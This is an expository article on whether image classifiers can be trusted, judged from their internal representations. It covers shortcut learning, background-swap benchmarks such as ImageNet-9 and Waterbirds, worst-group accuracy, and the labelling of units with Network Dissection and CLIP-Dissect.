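# Judging the trustworthiness of image classifiers from their internal representations

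## Trust, internal representations and shortcuts

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cow" or "camel", "melanoma" or "benign mole". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their decision rules from labelled pictures. A training procedure adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network's answers mostly agree with the labels. Developers then measure accuracy on a test set of pictures kept out of training. High accuracy shows that the network has some rule that works on pictures of this sort, but not which rule it is. A rule that relies on the grass behind a cow can score about as well as one that relies on the cow. Researchers therefore examine the numbers that the network computes between picture and label, to find out which features decide the label and whether a person would accept them as reasons.

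### From pixels to class scores

A photograph reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, that makes 150,528 numbers. The first layer computes a new list of numbers from these, the next layer computes another list from that one, and so on, often through dozens of layers. Each number in a list is an activation, and the usual recipe for it is short:

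$$a_j = \rho\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

Here the $a_i$ are activations in one layer and $a_j$ is an activation in the next. The weights $w_{ij}$ and the offset $b_j$ are learned in training, and $\rho$ is a simple function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. A layer's internal representation of a picture is the list of activations it computes for that picture. The last layer computes a score for each class as one more weighted sum, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. A standard formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the largest is the classifier's confidence.

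A unit is one element of a layer, either a single neuron or, in convolutional networks, a channel, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) extends the term to any single number that can be computed from the input. This includes directions, which are weighted combinations of units, and the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

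A concept is a feature that people can name, such as "curved horns" or "palm tree". Training does not require units to match concepts, but some do. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports units in a scene classifier that match a wide range of objects. Other units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers prefer directions to single units because directions may be less polysemantic.

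Matching a unit with a word requires a way to compare pictures with words, and many recent methods use CLIP, a family of models from OpenAI. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. Both encoders output vectors in the same space. A batch of $N$ picture-text pairs has $N \times N$ possible pairings. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for the $N$ true pairings and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ false ones. After training, a photograph of a palm lies closer to the phrase "palm tree" than to "fire engine", so a researcher can take the pictures that activate a unit most and find the nearest phrase. However, CLIP is itself a neural network that learned from web text,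 and the phrase it supplies can be wrong.

### Clever Hans and the cow on the beach

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse called Hans that tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but 2 of 35 when he could not. Questioners unknowingly tensed slightly as the taps approached the correct number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he stopped at that cue. Following the cue involved no arithmetic but gave correct answers in ordinary performances, so more sums of the usual kind would never have revealed that Hans was not calculating.

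The standard example of this problem in machine vision is a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed photographs of cows with the top five labels from a commercial recognition service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow by the sea, it returned "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", but not "cow". The likely explanation is that cows in training photographs nearly always stand on grass, so the service learned to rely partly on grass to recognize them. A few photographs cannot prove this, since they differ in more than the ground under the animal, but the paper also reports tests on wildlife camera images, in which a classifier's error rate rose from 19% at familiar sites to 41% at new ones.

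Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave such rules their now usual name, shortcuts, and a place in a classification of decision rules. Their toy problem is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The classification narrows in four steps:

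1. All possible rules, useless ones included. "Answer 'star' if there is a white pixel" is useless, because both shapes contain white pixels.
2. Rules that fit the training pictures. Some of these overfit, which means that they fail on new pictures of exactly the same kind.
3. Rules that also pass a test set drawn from the same distribution as the training set, which is the ordinary test in machine learning. Shape passes, but so does location, and so does counting white pixels, because the moons are smaller.
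4. The intended rule, here shape, which still works when the objects move or change size.

A classifier that relies on a shortcut does well on ordinary test data but fails once the data change in a way that should not matter. A small network trained by Geirhos and colleagues learned to classify shapes by their location, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes. Nothing in the training images indicated that it should use shape instead. The shortcut also depended on the network's design. A convolutional network could not have used it, because it applies the same filters at every location.

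A later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), distinguishes spurious correlations, which are in the data, from shortcuts, which are in the classifier. A correlation is spurious if it links the label to a feature that people don't regard as relevant to the task. It leads to a shortcut only when a model relies on it. Some spurious correlations come from the world, such as the one between cows and grass, since cows mostly stand on grass. Others come from the way someone gathered the pictures, as when one photographer's signature appears only on pictures of water birds. Finding a spurious feature in a dataset is therefore a reason to inspect the classifier, which may turn out not to rely on that feature.

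### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude towards a classifier, while trustworthiness is a property of the classifier itself. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines both in terms of a "contract", an explicit statement of what people rely on the model to do, such as "labels cows correctly in any landscape". A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can do what the contract states. A person trusts the model if they believe it can do this and accept the risk of being wrong. Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. For example, someone may trust a poor classifier because its interface looks expensive. That trust is unwarranted because making the classifier better or worse would not change it.

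Warranted trust has two sources in this account. Extrinsic trust comes from behaviour, as when patients trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the model really decides and finding that this matches one's idea of how it should decide. Inspecting internal representations is meant to supply intrinsic trust, but this requires the person to have a sound idea of how the model should decide. Somebody who doesn't know what a melanoma looks like gains no intrinsic trust from even a perfect explanation, and somebody with a wrong idea may approve of the wrong classifier. The inspection method must also be trustworthy. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Deep Learning*, apply that word to a method that properly reveals the model's rationale instead of producing pictures that people find agreeable.

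People easily mistake accuracy for trustworthiness. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers that both did very well on horse photographs in a public benchmark. They estimated each pixel's contribution to a classifier's score, called its relevance, by dividing the score among the pixels. The relevance fell on the horse and rider for a deep neural network, but on the lower left corner for an older type of model. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag in that corner. Cutting out the tag weakened the older model's decision but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse".

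Confidence does not help much in detecting shortcuts, because the classifier computes it from the same scores as the label. If grass raises the score for "cow", it raises the confidence too. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018) proposes a separate trust score, based on where an example lies relative to other examples. On data of low to medium dimension, this score identified right and wrong predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did. However, it concerns only whether a prediction is correct, and a classifier can label a cow correctly by relying on the grass.

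Robustness is harder to separate from trustworthiness because the word covers several things. One of them is resistance to adversarial attacks, which are tiny deliberate changes to a picture that change the label a classifier gives it. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained on attacked pictures. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training increased reliance on backgrounds across twenty models. Their analysis of a simple linear model suggests a reason. An attacker can make only a limited change. If the model uses only the proper features, the attacker can concentrate the whole change on them, but if the model also puts weight on spurious features, the attacker has to spread the change across both. This holds when the limit is on the overall size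 of the change. When the limit is only on the largest change to any one feature, the attacker can change every feature by the full amount, and the effect appears only if the spurious features are larger in scale than the proper ones. Adversarial training can therefore make a classifier harder to attack but worse at recognising objects against unusual backgrounds, such as cows on beaches.

### Encoded, used, and what else

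Anyone judging the cow classifier needs to know whether its internal representation encodes the expected feature, such as the animal's shape, whether the classifier uses that feature, and whether it uses anything else.

A feature is encoded if one can recover it from the activations. Researchers commonly check this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations to predict whether the feature is present. A feature is used if changing it inside the network changes the class score. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, point out that probes test only for encoding. TCAV, which tests how a class score responds to a chosen concept's direction, also gives evidence about use. Both methods test only the concepts that researchers choose, leaving the rest of the network unexamined. Matching units to concepts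 has a similar limit. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that a match does not show whether the unit plays the role of that concept in the prediction.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the value along one direction in the last internal representation is 1 when a cow's shape is present, and the value along another is 1 when grass is present. The classifier outputs "cow" when the weighted sum of these values exceeds 3.

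| Weight on shape | Weight on grass | Cow on grass | Cow on a beach | Empty pasture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4: cow | 4: cow | 0: no cow |
| 0 | 4 | 4: cow | 0: no cow | 4: cow |
| 2 | 2 | 4: cow | 2: no cow | 2: no cow |
| 4 | 4 | 8: cow | 4: cow | 4: cow |

All four classifiers get the ordinary photograph right, and a probe would find the cow's shape in each. The classifier with no weight on shape encodes it but doesn't use it. The classifier with weights of 2 and 2 uses the shape but still misses the cow on the beach. The classifier with weights of 4 and 4 recognizes the cow on the beach, and only the empty pasture shows that it still relies on a shortcut.

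One could also build a network that has no shape direction but gives the same answers as those in the second row. New weights in the last layer are enough to repair a network that encodes shape, but a network that doesn't encode it has to learn it. In real networks, changing the last layer is often enough. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks which seem to depend heavily on spurious features still learn the proper ones well, in some cases even when the training data contain no examples that break the correlation. The problem was largely that the last layer gave the spurious features too much weight.

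### Who does the expecting

All three questions presuppose that somebody knows which features are proper. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and the bird example in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* supports this. The background is spurious if the task is to tell water birds from land birds by their bodies. If the task is instead to classify the same pictures by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird's features are spurious.

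Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers to see what researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. In statistics the word means non-causal, but only 12 papers used it that way. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to hold on new data. The correlation was called irrelevant to the task in 104 papers, harmful in 80, and unlike what a human would use in 53 (a paper could count more than once). These standards can conflict. For example, a developer who wants a system to diagnose better than doctors cannot reject every feature that doctors ignore, because one of those features may be a discovery. Bell and Wang also describe a photograph of a person posing with a fish from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. Only the fish counts as a proper reason for the classification,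 because the photograph is labelled "tench" and the list of classes has no "angler".

Researchers get their expectations from several sources. The simplest is a written list. For the class "ox", Dreyer and colleagues listed curved horns, a wide muzzle and a large muscular body as valid features, and palm trees and watermarks as spurious ones. Medicine has ready-made clinical rules, such as the ABCDE rule for melanoma. Other researchers ask people which pictures belong together and compare their answers with the groupings in the internal representation. Others ask a language model for the typical features of a class. This takes little work even for a thousand classes, but it produces features that texts tend to mention, which may not be visible in a photograph. Each expectation applies to a particular class, not to the classifier as a whole. For example, wheels are a good reason to answer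 "sports car", but Dreyer and colleagues found that a widely used ImageNet classifier also relied on them for "ox", where they are a bad reason.

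## Experiments that change an image's background

A classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows should do worse when the grass is replaced. An experimenter can test this without access to the network's activations by changing the background, leaving the cow as it was, and comparing the classifier's answers. The same experiment can test conclusions that researchers draw from the activations. If they conclude that a classifier ignores backgrounds, then changing the background should not change its answers.

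The wildlife-camera study by Beery and colleagues was an early test of this kind with real photographs. The error rate roughly doubled at new sites, but a new site can differ from an old one in light, camera height and distance as well as scenery. Later researchers have often cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds instead.

### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a test that changes images' backgrounds, which researchers still use in 2026. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broader classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 450 test images for each. They located the objects using the boxes that come with many ImageNet images. Where they needed an outline, they used GrabCut, a standard program for separating an object from its surroundings.

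They then made seven altered versions of each image. Three remove the object: one covers its bounding box in black, another covers the box with tiles of the surrounding background, and a third blackens only the object, leaving its silhouette. A fourth version keeps the object and blackens everything else. The remaining three put the object on a background from another image. Mixed-Same uses an image from the object's own class, Mixed-Rand uses one from a random class, and Mixed-Next uses one from the next class on the list, so every dog appears on a background from a bird image.

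The background gap compares two of these versions:

$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

Both contain pasted objects, so comparing them should largely cancel out damage from the pasting and leave the effect of the background's class. The table gives results for two copies of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, one trained on all of ImageNet's classes and the other on only the nine broad ones.

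| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only, object tiled over | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The two copies are practically tied on the original images, so an ordinary test would give no reason to prefer either, but the second copy's background gap is more than twice as large. The table also shows why the comparison starts from Mixed-Same. The first copy loses 13.9 points between Original and Mixed-Same, although the new background still comes from the right class. Subtracting its Mixed-Rand score from its Original score would give 19.9 points, most of which has nothing to do with the class of the background.

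Across ten networks, the gap was about 6 to 14 points for those trained on all of ImageNet and about 13 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes. Preliminary experiments by Xiao and colleagues did not support either finer classes or more training images as the explanation for this difference, and Xiao and colleagues left the question open.

They also trained networks on images without objects. These networks reached 40 to 50% accuracy, where guessing gives 11%, so the backgrounds carry a good deal of information about the label. They also searched for the most damaging background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, some background made the classifier answer with the background's class. This rate should not be expected in ordinary use, because a search through so many backgrounds is bound to find some failures. A perhaps more telling result is that a single background, taken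 from an insect picture, made the classifier label 52% of the other objects "insect".

Training on Mixed-Rand images reduced reliance on backgrounds. A network trained this way was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on Mixed-Rand than one trained on the original images, and its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across all the test sets that contain the object. However, it was less accurate on the original images because it relied less on backgrounds, which are a useful cue there.

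More accurate networks tend to be better at identifying a hidden object from its background, but they also lose less accuracy when the object is visible and the background changes. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, tested 32 networks on ImageNet images in which a white patch hid the object. ResNet-18, a small network, named the hidden object in 0.9% of cases, and the most accurate network they list did so in 5.9%. When they kept the object and replaced the background with plain white or a texture, the stronger networks lost less accuracy. Xiao and colleagues found the same combination. The ability to infer an object from the scene is therefore different from the tendency to let the scene override a visible object, and a study that measures only one of them can make progress look better or worse than it is.

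### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

ImageNet-9 takes classifiers as they come and measures their reliance on backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) instead built a dataset, Waterbirds, that tempts a classifier to rely on them. They pasted pictures of water birds and land birds onto photographs of water or land, and made most of the pairs match. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the sizes of the four groups in the training set:

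| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Water bird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that looks only at the background gets 95% of these pictures right. It gets every picture in the two small groups wrong, but those hardly affect the average. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy as well:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \, \text{accuracy}_g$$

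where $g$ runs over the four combinations of bird and background. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 that had started from ImageNet weights reached an average accuracy of 93.6% but a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%. Several remedies raise the second number, among them retraining only the last layer on balanced data, which brought it to 90.7%.

Roder and Schweighofer's own remedy changes the training images. They marked the bird's rough position in 287 images and used these to train a second network to find birds. They then cut out the birds, filled in the holes, and trained the classifier on birds pasted at random onto the resulting backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose to about 92%, even when the original training set contained no birds on mismatched backgrounds. This is fairly direct evidence that the backgrounds had caused the failures, because the remedy broke the link between bird and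 background without changing the labels.

Large models that had never trained on Waterbirds did not necessarily do better. CLIP averaged 60.0%, with 31.5% on its worst group. SAM3, a model that outlines whatever a phrase describes, scored 38.0% on its worst group. Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, scored 70.6% when instructed to ignore the background, but much lower without that instruction. Yet CLIP scored between 79.6% and 92.4% on the worst groups of Spawrious, a set of computer-generated images of dogs in unusual surroundings. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that this is because web data contain a great many dogs, and because dogs are less tied to particular scenes than birds are to water. A model can evidently be sensitive to backgrounds for some classes and not for others, so a single robustness figure may not describe it well.

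Some networks may not pick up the Waterbirds correlation. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) wanted to test whether they could remove a spurious feature from the representations of three vision models: DINOv2, which learned from images without labels; SigLIP, a relative of CLIP; and an ordinary vision transformer (ViT). They planned to train probes on the unbalanced Waterbirds data, let them pick up the background, and then remove it. They dropped the test because the models did not seem to pick up the correlation. They mention this in an appendix, without figures or an explanation, so it is weak evidence. It does not necessarily contradict the other results, because a probe works with whatever a frozen network already encodes. If that network already separates water birds from land birds cleanly, the bird may be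 as easy to use as the background.

### Why training favours easy cues

Networks trained on Waterbirds often rely on the background, even though the bird predicts the label in every picture and the background in only 95%. Shah and colleagues (2020) studied this tendency under the name simplicity bias. When several features predict the label, the simple ones tend to dominate, whether or not they are relevant. Backgrounds are simple in this sense because they fill most of the picture and a small patch of blue or green often identifies them, whereas telling a gull from a crow requires finding the bird and comparing its parts.

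The arithmetic of training helps explain why the better cue, the bird itself, does not catch up with the background. The usual training loss for a picture is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the network's confidence in the correct class. This loss pushes the correct class's score up with a strength of $1-p$. At the start $p$ is about 0.5, so the 4,555 pictures in Waterbirds whose backgrounds match their birds together push with a strength of nearly 2,300. Either cue would reduce the loss on these pictures, and the network learns the easier one, the background, first. If the background soon gives $p = 0.99$ on them, their combined push falls to about 46, and learning about birds can then reduce their loss only slightly.

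The network is now confidently wrong on the remaining 240 pictures, the mismatched ones. Their combined push is almost 240, and they are the only pictures for which using the bird makes much difference. But a large network can also memorize them individually, which lowers the penalty without teaching it anything about birds in general.

If this account is right, removing the mismatched pictures should greatly reduce worst-group accuracy, even though they are only 5% of the data. When Roder and Schweighofer removed them, worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. With last-layer retraining, which had been one of the best remedies, it fell to 15.1% because there were no mismatched pictures to learn from.

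### The hardest backgrounds and the most distant ones

Random backgrounds mix easy cases with hard ones. The search by Xiao and colleagues found hard ones, but it did so separately for each picture and network, which leaves every network with a test of its own. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, looked in November 2026 for a single hard test that would work for many classifiers. The procedure had three steps:

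1. Li cut out 800 objects of eight kinds (car, bus, dog, truck, cat, airplane, horse and train) and took 800 pieces of background, also of eight kinds (sky, tree, concrete wall, grass, snow, sea, building and clouds). All came from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs.
2. Li split 40 ImageNet classifiers into two halves of similar accuracy. The first half classified every kind of object on every kind of background. There are 40,320 ways to give each kind of object a background kind of its own, and Li chose the one on which this half did worst.
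3. The second half then classified objects under the chosen pairing and under 200 random pairings, using 1,600 new photographs.

Pasting alone can confuse a classifier, so Li also pasted each object back onto its own surroundings as a check. A classifier stayed in the comparison only if its number of correct answers on 800 such pictures changed by no more than eight. Of the 20 classifiers in the second half, 14 passed. Their average accuracy was 50.3% on the random pairings and 43.7% on the hard one. The drop was almost the same with all 20 included. The check misses changes that cancel out, such as 50 new errors and 50 new correct answers, but it does rule out the simplest way pasting could have produced the result.

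Most of the fall comes from airplanes on buildings, which lost 22.9 points, and trucks on the sea, which lost 13.9. Cars did slightly better on clouds than on their random backgrounds. Without airplanes, trucks, buildings and the sea, the fall shrinks to about 3 points, too uncertain to meet the standard that Li had set in advance. It is also unclear whether the classifiers failed because the combinations were unfamiliar. In COCO, the sea appears in only 2% of the photographs with trucks, but buildings appear in 37% of those with airplanes. The classifiers learned from ImageNet, where the proportions may differ. Walls and windows may also make an airplane's outline harder to pick out. None of the 64 combinations clearly beat plain grey, not even airplanes against the sky, which suggests that some of the harm comes from interference rather than misleading evidence.

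Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, published the same month, varied the mismatch by degrees. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes, and inserted objects of other classes. To measure how far a new object was from the old one, they used the last layers of ten classifiers. Such a layer holds one list of weights per class, and the distance between classes $i$ and $j$ is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists:

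$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

They rescaled this and averaged it over the ten classifiers. All 35 models they then tested became less accurate as the distance grew, losing roughly 9 to 19 points between the nearest and farthest backgrounds. Some backgrounds reversed the trend, helping more when the object was unrelated to them. These were more often human surroundings, while nature scenes accounted for most of the decline.

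The decline also appeared with distances based on other vision networks that had learned without labels, so it isn't an artefact of the ten classifiers. It did not appear in the same form with distances from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, or from CLIP's text encoder. The decline seems to depend on how similarly a vision network represents two classes, and a person's sense of which things belong together may be a poor guide to which backgrounds will cause trouble.

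Bersch and colleagues also examined the internals of one model, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into small patches and gathers information from them into a summary that it uses to compute the class scores. They applied the last layer's weights to each patch separately to see which class it favoured. In some of the failures, many patches favoured the right class but the summary still led to a wrong answer. The right class was among the top five in 98.7% of these cases. A simple rule for choosing between the top two candidates, based partly on how tightly their patches clustered, raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the pictures used to set the rule. In the terms of the previous section, the model encoded the object in these cases but failed to use it. However, they do not explain most of the decline, because as distance grew, the main increase was in pictures where hardly any patch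 identified the object.

### CLIP and its relatives

Many current systems use an image encoder trained on captioned pictures. Captions mention scenes as well as objects, so training on them could either separate the two or tie them together. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) trained three encoders on the same 92 million captioned pictures and tested them on ImageNet-9. The first used CLIP's training objective (InfoNCE), the second used SigLIP's, and the third used a new one that drops the comparison with wrong captions. For each encoder, they trained a simple classifier on the original ImageNet-9 images.

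| Encoder | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 96.0% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 12.1 points |
| SigLIP | 96.4% | 89.4% | 78.4% | 11.1 points |
| LeVLJEPA | 97.0% | 91.0% | 79.8% | 11.3 points |

Kuhn and colleagues say their own encoder has the smallest loss in accuracy, which is true when measured from the original images. SigLIP has the smallest background gap, but its lead of 0.2 points is too small to mean anything on about 4,000 pictures. The 2020 ResNet-50, trained only on the nine classes, had a gap of 14.3 points, so six years and a very different kind of training have made a modest difference, at least at this scale.

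In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tested CLIP itself by using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each, from beaches to kitchens. One common version of CLIP scored 23.8 points lower on average than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The average includes the effect of anything else the editing model changed, so it is better read as an upper estimate of the background's effect.

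Agarwal and colleagues also disputed that backgrounds explain most of the difference in CLIP's error rates on CounterAnimal, a 2024 benchmark. It contains real photographs of 45 kinds of animal, divided into an easy set with common backgrounds and a hard set with uncommon ones. CLIP gets 32.1% of the easy photographs wrong and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues blocked CLIP's access to one region of a photograph at a time and recorded how much the match with its chosen label weakened. They called an error background-driven if the regions that mattered lay mostly outside the animal. Only 6.2% of the errors on the easy set and 7.3% of those on the hard set were background-driven. Such errors therefore rose from about 2.0% of photographs to 3.4%, while total errors rose by 14.5 percentage points. Far more of the errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar that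 CLIP took for a cheetah.

These numbers probably understate the role of backgrounds. A label can depend mostly on the animal's coat even when the grass determines whether that label is "jaguar" or "cheetah". The inspection method that produced the numbers could also be wrong. Still, they are a good reason not to treat a fall in accuracy as a measure of reliance on backgrounds when the two sets of photographs also differ in pose, distance and framing.

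### When the background is proper evidence

All these experiments treat reliance on backgrounds as a fault, but arguably it often isn't. Cows are more common in pastures than on beaches. People also use surroundings to recognize things, especially small or blurred ones, and a classifier that ignored surroundings would throw away information. The experiments support this. Xiao and colleagues estimate that for about 35% of the images, their classifiers needed the background to answer correctly, and training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures. Sehwag and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer from a background alone may reflect useful context as well as a bias in the data.

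Probability theory shows how much weight context deserves. Let $o$ be the appearance of the object and $s$ the scene. If the object's appearance does not depend on the scene once the class is fixed, then

$$\frac{P(\text{cow} \mid o, s)}{P(\text{not cow} \mid o, s)} = \frac{P(o \mid \text{cow})}{P(o \mid \text{not cow})} \times \frac{P(\text{cow} \mid s)}{P(\text{not cow} \mid s)}$$

Suppose the odds are 50 to 1 against an animal on a beach being a cow. In a sharp photograph, the animal's appearance might be 1,000 times as likely for a cow as for anything else, which makes the final odds 20 to 1 in favour of "cow". In a distant, blurred photograph, the appearance might favour a cow by only 5 to 1, which leaves the final odds at 10 to 1 against. So a sensible classifier uses the scene, but the scene should rarely outweigh a clear view of the animal. When a single insect background changes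 the label of half of all other objects, the classifier is either giving the scene too much weight or recognising the objects poorly.

The second factor in the formula also depends on where the pictures come from. A classifier learns it from the training set, so it becomes inaccurate when the classifier is used on pictures where animals and scenery appear together in different proportions. Whether context is acceptable evidence therefore depends on the contract, in the sense introduced earlier. The pasture is acceptable evidence for sorting holiday photographs much like those in the training set, but not for labelling cows in any landscape.

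A composite picture of a truck floating on the sea separates two cues that normally occur together, the object and its background, to show how much each contributes to the classifier's output. The picture is useful for this even though a weaker form of the objection is true, namely that failing on it doesn't matter in itself because nobody will ever photograph such a scene. Composites don't show how often the classifier will fail in use, because that depends on how often the cues occur separately in practice.

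### Cues that nobody varied

A background experiment tests only for reliance on the background, and it does not show which part of the background the classifier relies on. Replacing the background of the horse photographs described earlier would have removed the source tag and lowered the older model's score, but reliance on meadows or fences could have caused the same drop.

A test that changes only the background can't detect reliance on other cues. The most accurate of the 18 versions of CLIP that Agarwal and colleagues tested classified 65.2% of the pictures with new backgrounds correctly. When they also changed the viewpoint, accuracy fell to 36.7%, but the share of errors that came from the background hardly changed. When they shrank the object instead, accuracy fell to 39.3% and that share nearly doubled. Someone who had changed only the backgrounds would have learned nothing about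 the effect of viewpoint and would have underestimated the effect of the background on small objects.

Cues attached to the object are the hardest to catch this way. Suppose that nearly every training picture of some dog breed shows a dog with a red collar, and that the classifier has learned the collar. When an experimenter cuts out the dog and pastes it onto a new background, the collar stays on. The classifier then gives the right answer on grass, snow and sea, and its background gap is close to zero, but it fails on dogs of that breed without a collar. An experimenter who suspected the collar could quickly find the problem by editing it out, but the background results would give them no reason to suspect it.

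## Labelling what the units inside a classifier respond to

Looking inside the network could reveal the red collar even if nobody suspected it. If one unit responds strongly to red collars and a researcher labels it correctly, the researcher learns that the classifier encodes them. The label describes only what makes the unit respond, so the researcher must still test whether the response affects the class scores. If the label is wrong, the researcher would be testing the wrong feature.

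### Overlap with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated every unit as a possible detector of something and measured what it detected. They first assembled Broden, a collection of photographs with labels for over a thousand concepts, from scenes and objects down to textures and colours. Most of the labels mark exact regions of pixels. The units are convolutional channels, so each one produces a coarse map of activations over the picture. The method has four steps:

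1. Run every Broden picture through the network and record the unit's map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of all the map's values exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare the marked pixels $M$ with the pixels $L$ that carry the concept's label, over all the pictures together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

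This ratio, intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Suppose a picture has 16 squares, 6 showing a cow and 10 showing grass. A unit marks 4 squares, 3 on the cow and 1 on the grass. Its score for "cow" is 3 / (4 + 6 − 3) = 0.43, and its score for "grass" is 1 / (4 + 10 − 1) = 0.08, so the unit gets the label "cow".

Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04, which is lenient. If the marked and labelled regions are equally large, they need to share only about 8% of their area to pass. Fixing the marked regions at 0.5% of all pixels also limits the scores of large concepts. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, even a unit that responds to nothing else can score at most about 0.1. This makes background features such as grass and sky harder to identify, because they tend to cover much of the picture.

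People found many of the automatic labels reasonable, at least in later layers. They judged labels for units in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained here to recognize scenes. Among units that people could interpret in the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones.

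The method's main fault is that it can only assign labels that are in Broden. One unit that people described as a window detector got the label "chequered". A unit that responds to red collars might get the label "red" or "dog", or no label at all, and the researcher would miss the shortcut.

### Labels from CLIP

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without using labelled regions. It needs only a set of pictures and a list of candidate words, such as the 20,000 most common words in English. CLIP scores every picture against every word. The network under study then processes the same pictures, and the researcher records each unit's average activation on each picture. The method labels each unit with the word whose scores best match the unit's activations. Labelling five layers of a ResNet-50 took about four minutes, compared with more than four hours for Network Dissection.

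The results depend heavily on the measure used to choose the best match. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the final layer of a ResNet-50, where each unit stands for a known class, with the 1,000 class names as candidates. Cosine similarity between scores and activations gave the right name for only 15.9% of the units. Their preferred measure, which considers only the 100 pictures that activate a unit most and marks down words that would also suit many other units, gave the right name for 95%.

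Labelling the final units in this test is easier than labelling a hidden layer, because training pushes each final unit to match a class name and the list of possible labels included the right name. Oikarinen and Weng assessed the labels of 500 randomly chosen units and found that 65.5% were a good match.

The method can name things that none of the pictures show. With CIFAR-100, an image collection that contains no birds, it still found the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified two heron units from pictures that included dolphins and dinosaurs. Anyone can check a final-layer label against the class name, but hidden units have no class names, so a researcher who saw "heron" beside pictures of dolphins would have no good way to tell whether the label was right.

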